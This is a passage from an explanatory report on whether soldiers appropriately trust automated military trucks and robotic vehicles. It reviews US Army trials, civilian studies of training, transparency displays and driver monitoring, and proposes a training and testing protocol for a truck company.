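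A deeper problem with this praise is that a soldier who had stopped supervising a truck that still needed supervision would say the same. Drivers are likely to be more grateful the more of their job they have handed over.

Using volunteers can also make a system look more popular than it is. If 60 per cent of the drivers in a unit like automation and are three times as likely as the others to volunteer for a trial, about 82 per cent of the volunteers will like it. An army can avoid this by equipping a whole company, as happened at Fort Polk, but soldiers may then hesitate to criticise a project that their commanders support.

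Stevenson's study has a different limitation because its participants were paid volunteers. Their results can show that watching is less work than steering, which is probably true of most people, but not how a soldier's workload changes when she is tired, under fire or responsible for a real truck, or whether an experienced military driver would accept the automation.

Some soldiers have been less enthusiastic than the makers' accounts suggest. Erwin's *Who's driving?* describes a six-week Army experiment at Fort Knox, Kentucky, that measured soldiers' workload and performance while they operated two unmanned Stryker armoured vehicles. Their feedback challenged some common assumptions about robots in combat, and the headline calls the robots helpful but potentially "irritating".

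### Good scores with little trust

The fullest record of soldiers' trust comes from Fort Carson, Colorado, where the Army tested armed robotic combat vehicles in 2020. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022), Brewer, Baker and colleagues of the Army Research Laboratory report on 12 soldiers from one platoon. Eight operated the robots or fired the robots' weapons from inside modified armoured vehicles, and the other four crewed those vehicles. All had practised first in simulation and then on the real equipment.

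Four robot crews each went through seven live-fire engagements. Evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, and a crew needed 70 to qualify. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. A novice crew had four of the five failures because it was slow to find and hit its targets.

The soldiers who ran the robots nevertheless gave them poor marks on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral:

| Average rating of the robot | Operators | Gunners |
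|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Safe | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Trustworthy | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Capable of autonomy | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The operators' ratings of their trust in the cameras and related systems also averaged 26 out of 100, compared with 43 to 52 for the other three roles. These numbers come from very few people. The operators' averages and spreads are consistent with seven completed questionnaires, five of them with the lowest possible mark for trustworthiness. If so, some of the four operators answered more than once.

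The gunnery scores and the ratings are compatible because they measure different things. The scores show how well the crews found and hit targets. Soldiers did many tasks by hand, so a crew could shoot well without ever using the robot's self-driving. An army that looked only at the scores might conclude that soldiers had accepted the automation, when they had largely avoided using it.

Brewer and colleagues call the soldiers' trust "less than optimal" and say the soldiers were slow to adapt to the technology despite substantial training. But the systems were at an early stage of development. Displays had technical faults, some failures came without a clear explanation, and the Army had limited the robots' speed in autonomous mode for safety. A soldier who chose to drive such a robot by hand may have judged it correctly. To call that choice disuse, the researchers would need to show that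 the robot would have done the job as well as the soldier did, and they report no measurement of this.

The speed limit alone could explain some of the manual driving, because even a soldier who trusted the robot completely would take over if it was too slow for the mission.

The gunners thought the robot's self-driving was a problem even though they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If trust spreads this way, a convoy's drivers could turn against a good system because one sergeant had trouble with it, or relax because their friends have had none. The opinions of 12 soldiers from one platoon would also not be independent.

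The researchers also looked for signs of good teamwork in the crews' speech. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 6 to 8 per cent of most transcripts but only about 4 per cent in the worst-scoring run. With only four transcripts, this is at most a reason to investigate further. A crew that finds targets has more to say about what it sees, so the words could be a result of good shooting rather than evidence of trust.

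By August 2025 the Army had cancelled its plans to buy robotic combat vehicles, so these soldiers were reacting to machines that later soldiers may never use. The more lasting finding is that soldiers often worked by hand when they had the choice. This is better evidence about acceptance than praise from soldiers who had to use a system.

### From prototypes to units in 2025 and 2026

The Army's main effort to automate supply trucks is now the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), which puts self-driving kits on the Palletized Load System, a heavy truck. Higgins (2023), in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*, reports that the Army first paid three companies for four prototypes each. It then narrowed the field to Carnegie Robotics and Forterra (Breaking Defense, *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*, 2025). The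 Army has since picked Carnegie Robotics and aims to issue prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027, around spring 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

The U.S. Army announced in a May 2026 contract notice, *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)*, that it intends to award a ten-year production contract. The trucks are to follow a leader, drive between preset points or be driven remotely by a soldier. If the Army commits to production before a unit has used the prototypes for long, it may learn about soldiers' trust too late to change the basic design. The software should be easier to revise, as the grid lines at Fort Polk were.

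Army officials think automated convoys could raise a truck company's output by about 50 per cent, according to OEM Off-Highway's *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*, an article from a parts supplier. A 16-minute simulation can't show how that would affect workload. Hormann said that trucks and robots don't need rest but the soldier in the lead truck does, and that a long haul can last 17 hours. With one driver leading nine driverless trucks, a company could let its other drivers sleep and rotate them through the lead, or it could send them all out to lead more convoys. Drivers could therefore end up better rested or more tired, depending on how commanders use the people the technology frees.

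The Army is also trying automation on the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light vehicle that carries soldiers across country. In August 2025 it awarded $15.5 million to Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI to equip some of these vehicles, with soldiers due to evaluate them in May 2026. Major General Glenn Dean said after an assessment in 2024 that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy", according to Military Times. The vehicles he had seen were driving on trails and unimproved roads rather than truly off road. The technology may well have improved since then, so if soldiers in 2026 were still wary because of what they had seen in 2024, their wariness would be reasonable but based on outdated evidence.

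Soldiers have used Overland AI's own driverless vehicle, the ULTRA, in larger exercises. For a 2025 exercise in the country of Georgia, a mortarman from the 173rd Airborne Brigade began training about two months before the resupply tests, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype*. In 2026 a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division used four ULTRAs in a demanding training rotation. The company's chief executive said in ASDNews' *Overland AI Completes Successful Deployment with 3rd Brigade 82nd Airborne Division* (2026) that soldiers had found new missions for the vehicles on their own.

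If that is accurate, it is a better sign of acceptance than a compliment, because soldiers rarely find extra jobs for equipment they dislike. The evidence would be more convincing with a count of the missions soldiers assigned to the vehicles and the ones they kept for themselves. It also concerns an unoccupied vehicle, and a soldier may be willing to send one loaded with mortar rounds down a track where she wouldn't ride in it.

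Soldiers at two American bases may soon ride in self-driving vehicles. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* that five company teams are competing to move people and supplies at Fort Benning and Fort Hood, and that vehicles reached Fort Benning in November. Human drivers are first mapping the approved routes. The companies will then test the vehicles with safety drivers aboard before running any without them. Forterra plans to let soldiers order rides through an app. If soldiers could also choose a vehicle with a human driver, their choices would provide a simple measure of acceptance. That measure would reveal little about convoys, because the base routes are mapped in advance and passengers have nothing to supervise.

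The Army announced new formations to test autonomous systems in October 2026 (Federal News Network, *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare*, 2026). It also plans to test supply-hauling robots for Arctic use at Camp Ripley, Minnesota (Peck, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, 2026). Trials like this could show soldiers how automation performs in a wider range of conditions, which would help them calibrate their trust more than another thousand miles on a dry road would.

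### Why overtrust is so hard to catch in a trial

None of these results measures overtrust, which requires knowing what the system can do at a given moment and what the soldier believes or does then. The trust ratings from Fort Carson have no matching measure of the robots' ability. Stevenson measured workload but not trust, and recommends studying how trust changes with repeated exposure. The Fort Bliss trial had a robot with a known blind spot but no count of the cones it hit.

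If the trucks are reliable, waiting for a natural failure would take too long, so researchers would have to stage one. They could perhaps make a following truck lose track of a dummy vehicle on a closed course, with a hidden safety system ready to brake. Each soldier could be truly surprised only once, because she would watch the truck more closely afterward.

A trial could test whether trouble-free driving makes soldiers less likely to respond in time by surprising one group on its first day and another after a month without trouble. If the month lowered the share who respond in time from 95 to 80 per cent, the trial would need about 75 soldiers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The Fort Carson trial had 12 soldiers. The 41st Transportation Company, which had 60 trucks, would have needed more than two drivers per truck to provide 150 soldiers.

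All these trials were American. British, German or Australian drivers might react differently, particularly if their commanders gave them more freedom to switch the automation off. An army could best compare these drivers by staging the same failure for each group and recording where each driver was looking when it happened.

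## Training, displays and driver monitoring that match trust to ability

Armies will probably put automated trucks into service before anyone has run a trial large enough to measure overtrust, so commanders will have to choose remedies on partial evidence. A good remedy makes drivers rely on the automation more when it can handle the driving and less when it can't. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, suggest a similar benchmark, calibrated trust, for designing both the automation and the information drivers get about it.

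### Why a rise in average trust proves little

Signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of situation apart, combines a driver's needed and needless takeovers in one score:

sensitivity = z(needed takeovers) − z(needless takeovers)

"Needed takeovers" is the share of situations beyond the truck's ability in which the driver takes over. "Needless takeovers" is the share of situations the truck can handle in which she takes over. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The table uses invented figures for one driver.

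| Lesson | Needed takeovers | Needless takeovers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Reassures her | 63% | 9% | 1.7 |
| Alarms her | 91% | 37% | 1.7 |
| Teaches her to tell the situations apart | 91% | 9% | 2.7 |

Reassuring the driver raises her trust and more than halves her needless takeovers, but the share of failures she misses rises from 20 to 37 per cent. Alarming her lowers her trust, and she misses fewer failures but takes over needlessly more often. An army might still choose the alarming lesson for a mountain road, accepting some disuse of the automation in return for safety.

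### Explaining the limits

The obvious way to train drivers is to list what the system can't do. In two civilian experiments, DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, compared this with a simpler message, called "responsibility-focused" training. One eight-minute video covered 41 situations in which adaptive cruise control or lane keeping might fail. The responsibility-focused video was the same length but showed only two situations, each first with a driver who was looking at a phone and crashed, then with a driver who was watching the road and took over in time.

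In one experiment, about 60 people watched dashcam clips and said what they would do if the systems were on. Half the clips called for the driver to step in. After watching one of two videos, people who had never used such systems were better at recognizing which clips those were, and they still were at least four weeks later. Experienced users didn't improve. Familiarity with the clips may explain some of the improvement, because everyone saw the same 16 clips three times and there was no comparison group that went without a video.

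The long list also made people more inclined to take over whether or not they needed to, though the difference between the videos had faded by the follow-up. Interviews suggested that the list put some newcomers off using the systems at all. Neither video did much to discourage distraction. Before watching, 61 per cent of people said they would be more likely to do other tasks with the systems on, and about half still said so afterwards.

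DeGuzman then tested the videos in a simulator with a distracting task and a monitor that reminded drivers to watch the road. Before any sign of trouble, drivers who had seen the responsibility video made 75 per cent fewer glances of three seconds or more at the task than untrained drivers, and 65 per cent fewer than drivers who had seen the list. They also took over earlier than both groups. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), the journal version, adds in its abstract that even untrained drivers took over faster than those who had learned the list.

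The groups' trust ratings and knowledge scores didn't differ significantly, so a questionnaire would have missed the benefit. But the responsibility video didn't make drivers detectably better at choosing when to step in. Drivers took over in 250 of the 291 events, which included some that needed action and others that only looked as if they might.

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports a similar result from two civilian experiments with 60 people each. Every kind of training raised knowledge, and lessons in a real car raised it more than videos did. But no kind led to significantly better decisions than the others about switching the system off where it wouldn't work reliably. Everyone had some training before the simulator drive, so the experiments can't show how untrained drivers would have decided.

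In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how training affected drivers' later use of automation on real roads. They gave 36 middle-aged and older drivers who were new to the systems either an owner's manual, a short illustrated guide on a tablet, or simulator practice with eight failures. On a drive within a week, the tablet group switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and cruise control 1.45 times as often.

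The researchers call this safer engagement, but they counted button presses without recording whether the system suited the road at the time. A more encouraging sign is that the tablet group didn't leave cruise control on for longer stretches as the drive went on, whereas the manual readers did. An army should worry about that kind of drift towards longer use on a long haul.

These results favour giving a truck company's drivers a short lesson on their job, followed by the few system limits they will meet on their own routes. DeGuzman cites a 2023 simulator study that supports teaching both. Drivers who learned about their role and the limits used cruise control more than drivers who learned only the limits.

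### Letting drivers experience failures

Seeing automation fail during training reduces complacency more than being warned that it may fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid fail to raise alarms, while others were only told that failures might occur. The first group was later less complacent about the alarms and overlooked fewer faults. But they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses, which had not failed during training.

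If trucks work the same way, a driver who has seen her truck lose track of the vehicle ahead in dust will watch for that but may still trust its steering too much. Trainers would need to stage a failure of each function that matters. They should also say how rare failures really are, because a driver who sees five failures in 20 practice runs might otherwise conclude that the truck fails a quarter of the time.

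*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. According to the review, training and instructions also can't prevent "automation bias", in which people act on a machine's bad advice or fail to act because it gave none. That claim seems slightly too strong, since Bahner and colleagues' trainees overlooked fewer faults, but it is a good reason not to depend on training alone.

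Drivers also need to practise taking over. The RAC Foundation's *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* proposes a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess and takeover". That order works when the driver has plenty of notice, but a soldier in a convoy may have only two seconds, so she should press the pedal first and assess afterwards. She should then say aloud which functions are still on, since many civilian drivers are mistaken about this.

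### Refreshers and software updates

The civilian study that followed cruise control users for two months found that drivers forget limits they never encounter. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* describes a tutor that reminds the driver of a limit when she meets a related situation. It explains rare situations when she is in similar but more common ones, so it could mention missing lane lines when the paint starts to look worn. It introduces another of the car's systems only after she has driven safely with the current one for a set distance, such as 500 km.

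Software updates are a harder problem because they can make what drivers have correctly learned about the truck out of date. Suppose engineers stop the truck from braking for bushes by making it ignore small stationary objects. Drivers will notice less needless braking and may trust the truck more, even though it is now worse at detecting debris. Nobody seems to have tested refresher training after updates like this. A sensible minimum would be to give drivers a note on what the truck no longer does and one staged example. If only part of the fleet has the update, each cab should also show which version it is running.

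### What a display should show

The US Army has tested whether people trust an unmanned vehicle more when they can see the reasons for its condition. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had three groups of 15 college students monitor a simulated ground vehicle travelling with a squad.

One group saw only coloured status icons for the vehicle's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. A second group also saw map zones, such as areas of rough ground or radio jamming, that helped explain changes in the icons. The last group saw all this plus the vehicle's predicted condition at the end of the route and markings for uncertain zones.

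| Average result | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Correct answers on the four questions used to compare all groups | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Workload (0–100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |
| Usability (0–100) | 66 | 78 | 70 |

Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without projections. The difference between groups in how trust changed was barely significant (p = 0.045), and follow-up tests found no significant difference between any two groups. Another trust questionnaire showed no such pattern (p = 0.68). The groups' answers to the four questions differed significantly when analyzed together (p = 0.014), but not on any single question. Differences in workload and usability could be due to chance.

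The zones did give people information they otherwise lacked. When asked why one of the vehicle's resources had fallen, the two groups with zones scored 86 and 79 per cent, against 31 per cent for the group without them. The projections were less successful. Of the 15 people who had them, 12 named the basic status icons as useful, but none named the predicted icons or the uncertainty markings.

Boyce and colleagues say their results are best treated as a pilot study because the groups were small. A more basic limitation is that the students couldn't take control of the vehicle and the researchers didn't vary its reliability, so the experiment can't show whether any display helped people rely on the vehicle at the right times. The paper lists Lee and See's recommendation to favor "appropriate trust" over high trust, yet its own hypothesis was that more information would raise trust.

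Other research on automation failures is more encouraging. Slides published by the National Academies cite a review of 15 studies of transparency, defined broadly to include training in how automation works. Transparency reduced the ill effects of a failure in 12 of the studies and worsened them in none.

But a display can also encourage drivers to rely too much on the automation. He (2020) found that drivers of simulated automated cars anticipated less when a display combined takeover requests with information about the automation's capability, possibly because they relied on it too much. Adding information about the surrounding traffic seemed to help. The spoken messages in the Michigan experiment also increased reliance, but they were always correct.

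For a follower truck, a useful display might show whether the truck's sensors can detect the leader or the truck is only estimating the leader's position and, if so, for how long. Suppose the display turns from green to amber when the leader's position is uncertain. The truck fails in ten of 1,000 minutes of driving, and the display is amber in eight of those ten and in 40 minutes without a failure. The chance of failure is then 8 in 48 (17 per cent) in an amber minute and 2 in 952 (0.2 per cent) in a green one.

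The driver can therefore learn a great deal from the display about when to watch closely. But if she stops watching whenever it is green, she will miss two of the ten failures. The problem is worse if the system can't detect that dust has blinded its sensors, as happened with sun glare in some of the Tesla crashes.

### Watching the driver

Driver monitors mostly check the hands or the eyes. A sensor in the steering wheel detects touch or a slight twist, while a camera, usually with its own infrared light, estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. Neither can detect whether the driver has understood what they see. In the San Antonio crash, the monitor classed the driver as attentive.

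Alerts can still shorten glances. DeGuzman describes a 2018 test-track study in which a monitor warned drivers who looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, or for most of a 12-second period. They made fewer long glances away from the road than drivers without a monitor. The researchers had also told the monitored drivers to watch the road as if driving by hand, so the instruction may explain some of the difference. A limit of 3.4 seconds is also long for a convoy, since a truck at 55 mph travels 84 metres in that time.

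False alerts may undo some of the benefit. In DeGuzman's simulator study, each extra percentage point in the visual alert's false-alarm rate was associated with about 5 per cent more glances of three seconds or longer at the distracting task. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if drivers learn to ignore a monitor that is often wrong.

The evidence that the same sensors can measure trust is poor. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, hand position was unrelated to nearly all the questionnaire ratings. The researchers expected distrustful drivers to keep their hands higher on the wheel, but the only significant link was in the opposite direction, with Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust keeping their hands higher.

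Gaze is just as hard to interpret. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, showed 13 people aggressive and hesitant automated driving in a simulator. Aggressive driving clearly lowered their trust, but hesitant driving didn't (p = 0.77). The number of long fixations, in which the eyes rest on one spot, rose far more with the hesitant car, from 115 to 201. That car moved slowly and made long stops, so people may have had more time to stare.

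Military conditions would probably make driver monitoring harder, although little testing seems to have been published. Night-vision goggles cover the eyes, and a helmet can hide part of the face. The monitor could use head direction instead, but a driver can face forward while reading a map on her helmet display. The camera's infrared light might be visible to an enemy with night-vision equipment. Thick gloves could defeat a touch sensor, and on a rough track, jolts through the wheel could register as a driver's hands.

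The hardest problem is that a soldier scanning for an ambush looks inattentive to a driver monitor. If she searches a ridge for four seconds three times a minute, a monitor with a 3.4-second limit will alert her 180 times an hour. Engineers could instead tie the limit to the convoy's speed and spacing. At 55 mph, it would allow about four seconds with a 150-metre gap and almost none with a 50-metre gap. The limit would then reflect how long she can look away, for any reason, and still respond in time if the leader brakes normally. To set it, engineers would need to know how quickly drivers respond when they aren't expecting trouble. This approach would not address steering failures.

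### Who watches the road

The crew and its commander have to decide whether the driver should be scanning the ridge, because a monitor can't determine this. Thomas Ferris, a Texas A&M University researcher on the Army's crew-reduction programme, asks, "when and how does the human know to regain responsibility of the driving?" His team compared helmet-mounted and vehicle-mounted displays on eight driving courses at Camp Grayling in Michigan and planned to add more automation next.

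No experiment seems to have compared crew rules for partially automated trucks, so any advice rests on judgement. One rule might be that someone is always responsible for the road, and that this job changes hands only when both people say so, as when pilots hand over an aircraft's controls. If the soldier in the passenger seat can't reach the brake, the driver should keep the job whenever the truck is moving. A soldier alone in a cab should leave most of the scanning to other vehicles unless the gap is long enough for her to scan and watch the road.

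Two people watching the road may be little safer than one if each relaxes because the other is there. If each independently catches 90 per cent of failures, together they miss only 1 per cent. If each catches only 70 per cent, together they miss 9 per cent, almost as many as the 10 per cent that one careful person would miss alone. The review of complacency found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so a commander should give one person the job rather than assume that two will share it.

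The convoy commander should decide in advance on which stretches of road and in what visibility drivers may use the automation. A rule such as "off when you can't see the truck ahead" is easier to follow in a dust cloud than a general instruction to be cautious. Drivers should still be free to switch the system off at any time without having to justify it.

Responsibility should depend on these decisions. The driver is responsible for watching the road, and the commander is responsible for allowing automation where it was known not to work. If the system fails within its stated limits and gives an attentive driver too little time to respond, neither the driver nor the commander should be blamed.

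### Measuring trust in the field

The US Defense Department set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways to measure whether people trust military AI appropriately. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Army's part of this work, which collected data from 114 soldiers at six events. The events ranged from a table-top war game to live firing and covered armed drones, four-legged robots and planning software, but not trucks.

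Existing questionnaires came mostly from civilians and inexperienced soldiers, so the team wrote a new one with advice from West Point. Soldiers used it to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly fire. At several events, they filled it in before training, after training and after using the equipment.

Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. They found groups about how well the device worked, how dangerous it was and how it compared with a soldier, plus a puzzling one in which positive questions about trust counted negatively.

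Their recordings may be more useful. The researchers spent a month with soldiers, from before their training until after the exercises. They fitted operators with body cameras and audio recorders, and filmed missions from tripods. A truck company could use the same method to check whether a driver who says she doesn't trust the truck still takes her eyes off the road.

At one live event, the team also assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. This design is well suited to studying calibration, because trust should differ when performance does. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. At the time of the 2025 paper, the team was still analysing its data.

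*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) argues that favourable ratings are weaker evidence of reliance than what people delegate, how they monitor it and how they respond to its limits. It also warns that a good conversation with a car after a driving error could restore acceptance before the driving has improved. After engineers fix a truck's steering, the company should therefore look at how drivers use the steering, not at whether they like the truck again.

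### A protocol for one truck company

Suppose a company with 60 partially automated trucks and 80 drivers carries supplies along a paved road with one long gravel section. It could combine these remedies as follows.

| Step | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Map the limits | Engineers test the trucks on the route in clear air and dust, and mark where they fail | Judgement |
| Teach the job | A short lesson contrasts watching with not watching, then covers the limits on this route | Civilian simulator evidence |
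| Stage failures | On a closed course, each driver experiences a failure of steering, braking and leader tracking | Evidence from a simulated plant; judgement for trucks |
| Practise takeovers | Drivers act first, then say what the truck still controls | Judgement, based on surveys of confused drivers |
| Improve the display | The cab shows whether the truck can see the leader | Mixed evidence |
| Set crew rules | One named person watches the road, and the commander decides where automation is allowed | Judgement |
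| Monitor drivers | Trucks record head direction, and alerts depend on speed and gap | Civilian evidence for alerts; judgement for the limit |
| Refresh | Drivers repeat rare failures every three months and after any update that changes a limit | Evidence of forgetting; judgement on timing |

The company should also test whether the lesson and the practice work. It could pick 40 drivers at random to take a closed-course test before training, and the other 40 could take it afterwards. Each driver would face ten situations, nine that the truck can handle and one staged failure. The trained drivers would probably be more alert to failures than usual because they had recently practised with them.

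Suppose the untrained drivers take over in 28 of the 40 situations that need it and in 108 of the 360 that don't, while the trained drivers take over in 34 of the 40 and 72 of the 360. The trained drivers miss fewer necessary takeovers and make fewer unnecessary ones, and sensitivity rises from 1.0 to 1.9. If they had instead taken over in 34 of the 40 and 180 of the 360, sensitivity would still be 1.0, and the training would only have made them more cautious.

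Even the good result, a rise from 28 to 34, could easily be luck (p is about 0.1). To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement from 70 to 85 per cent, the Army would need about 120 drivers in each half of the test, which would take three companies of this size.
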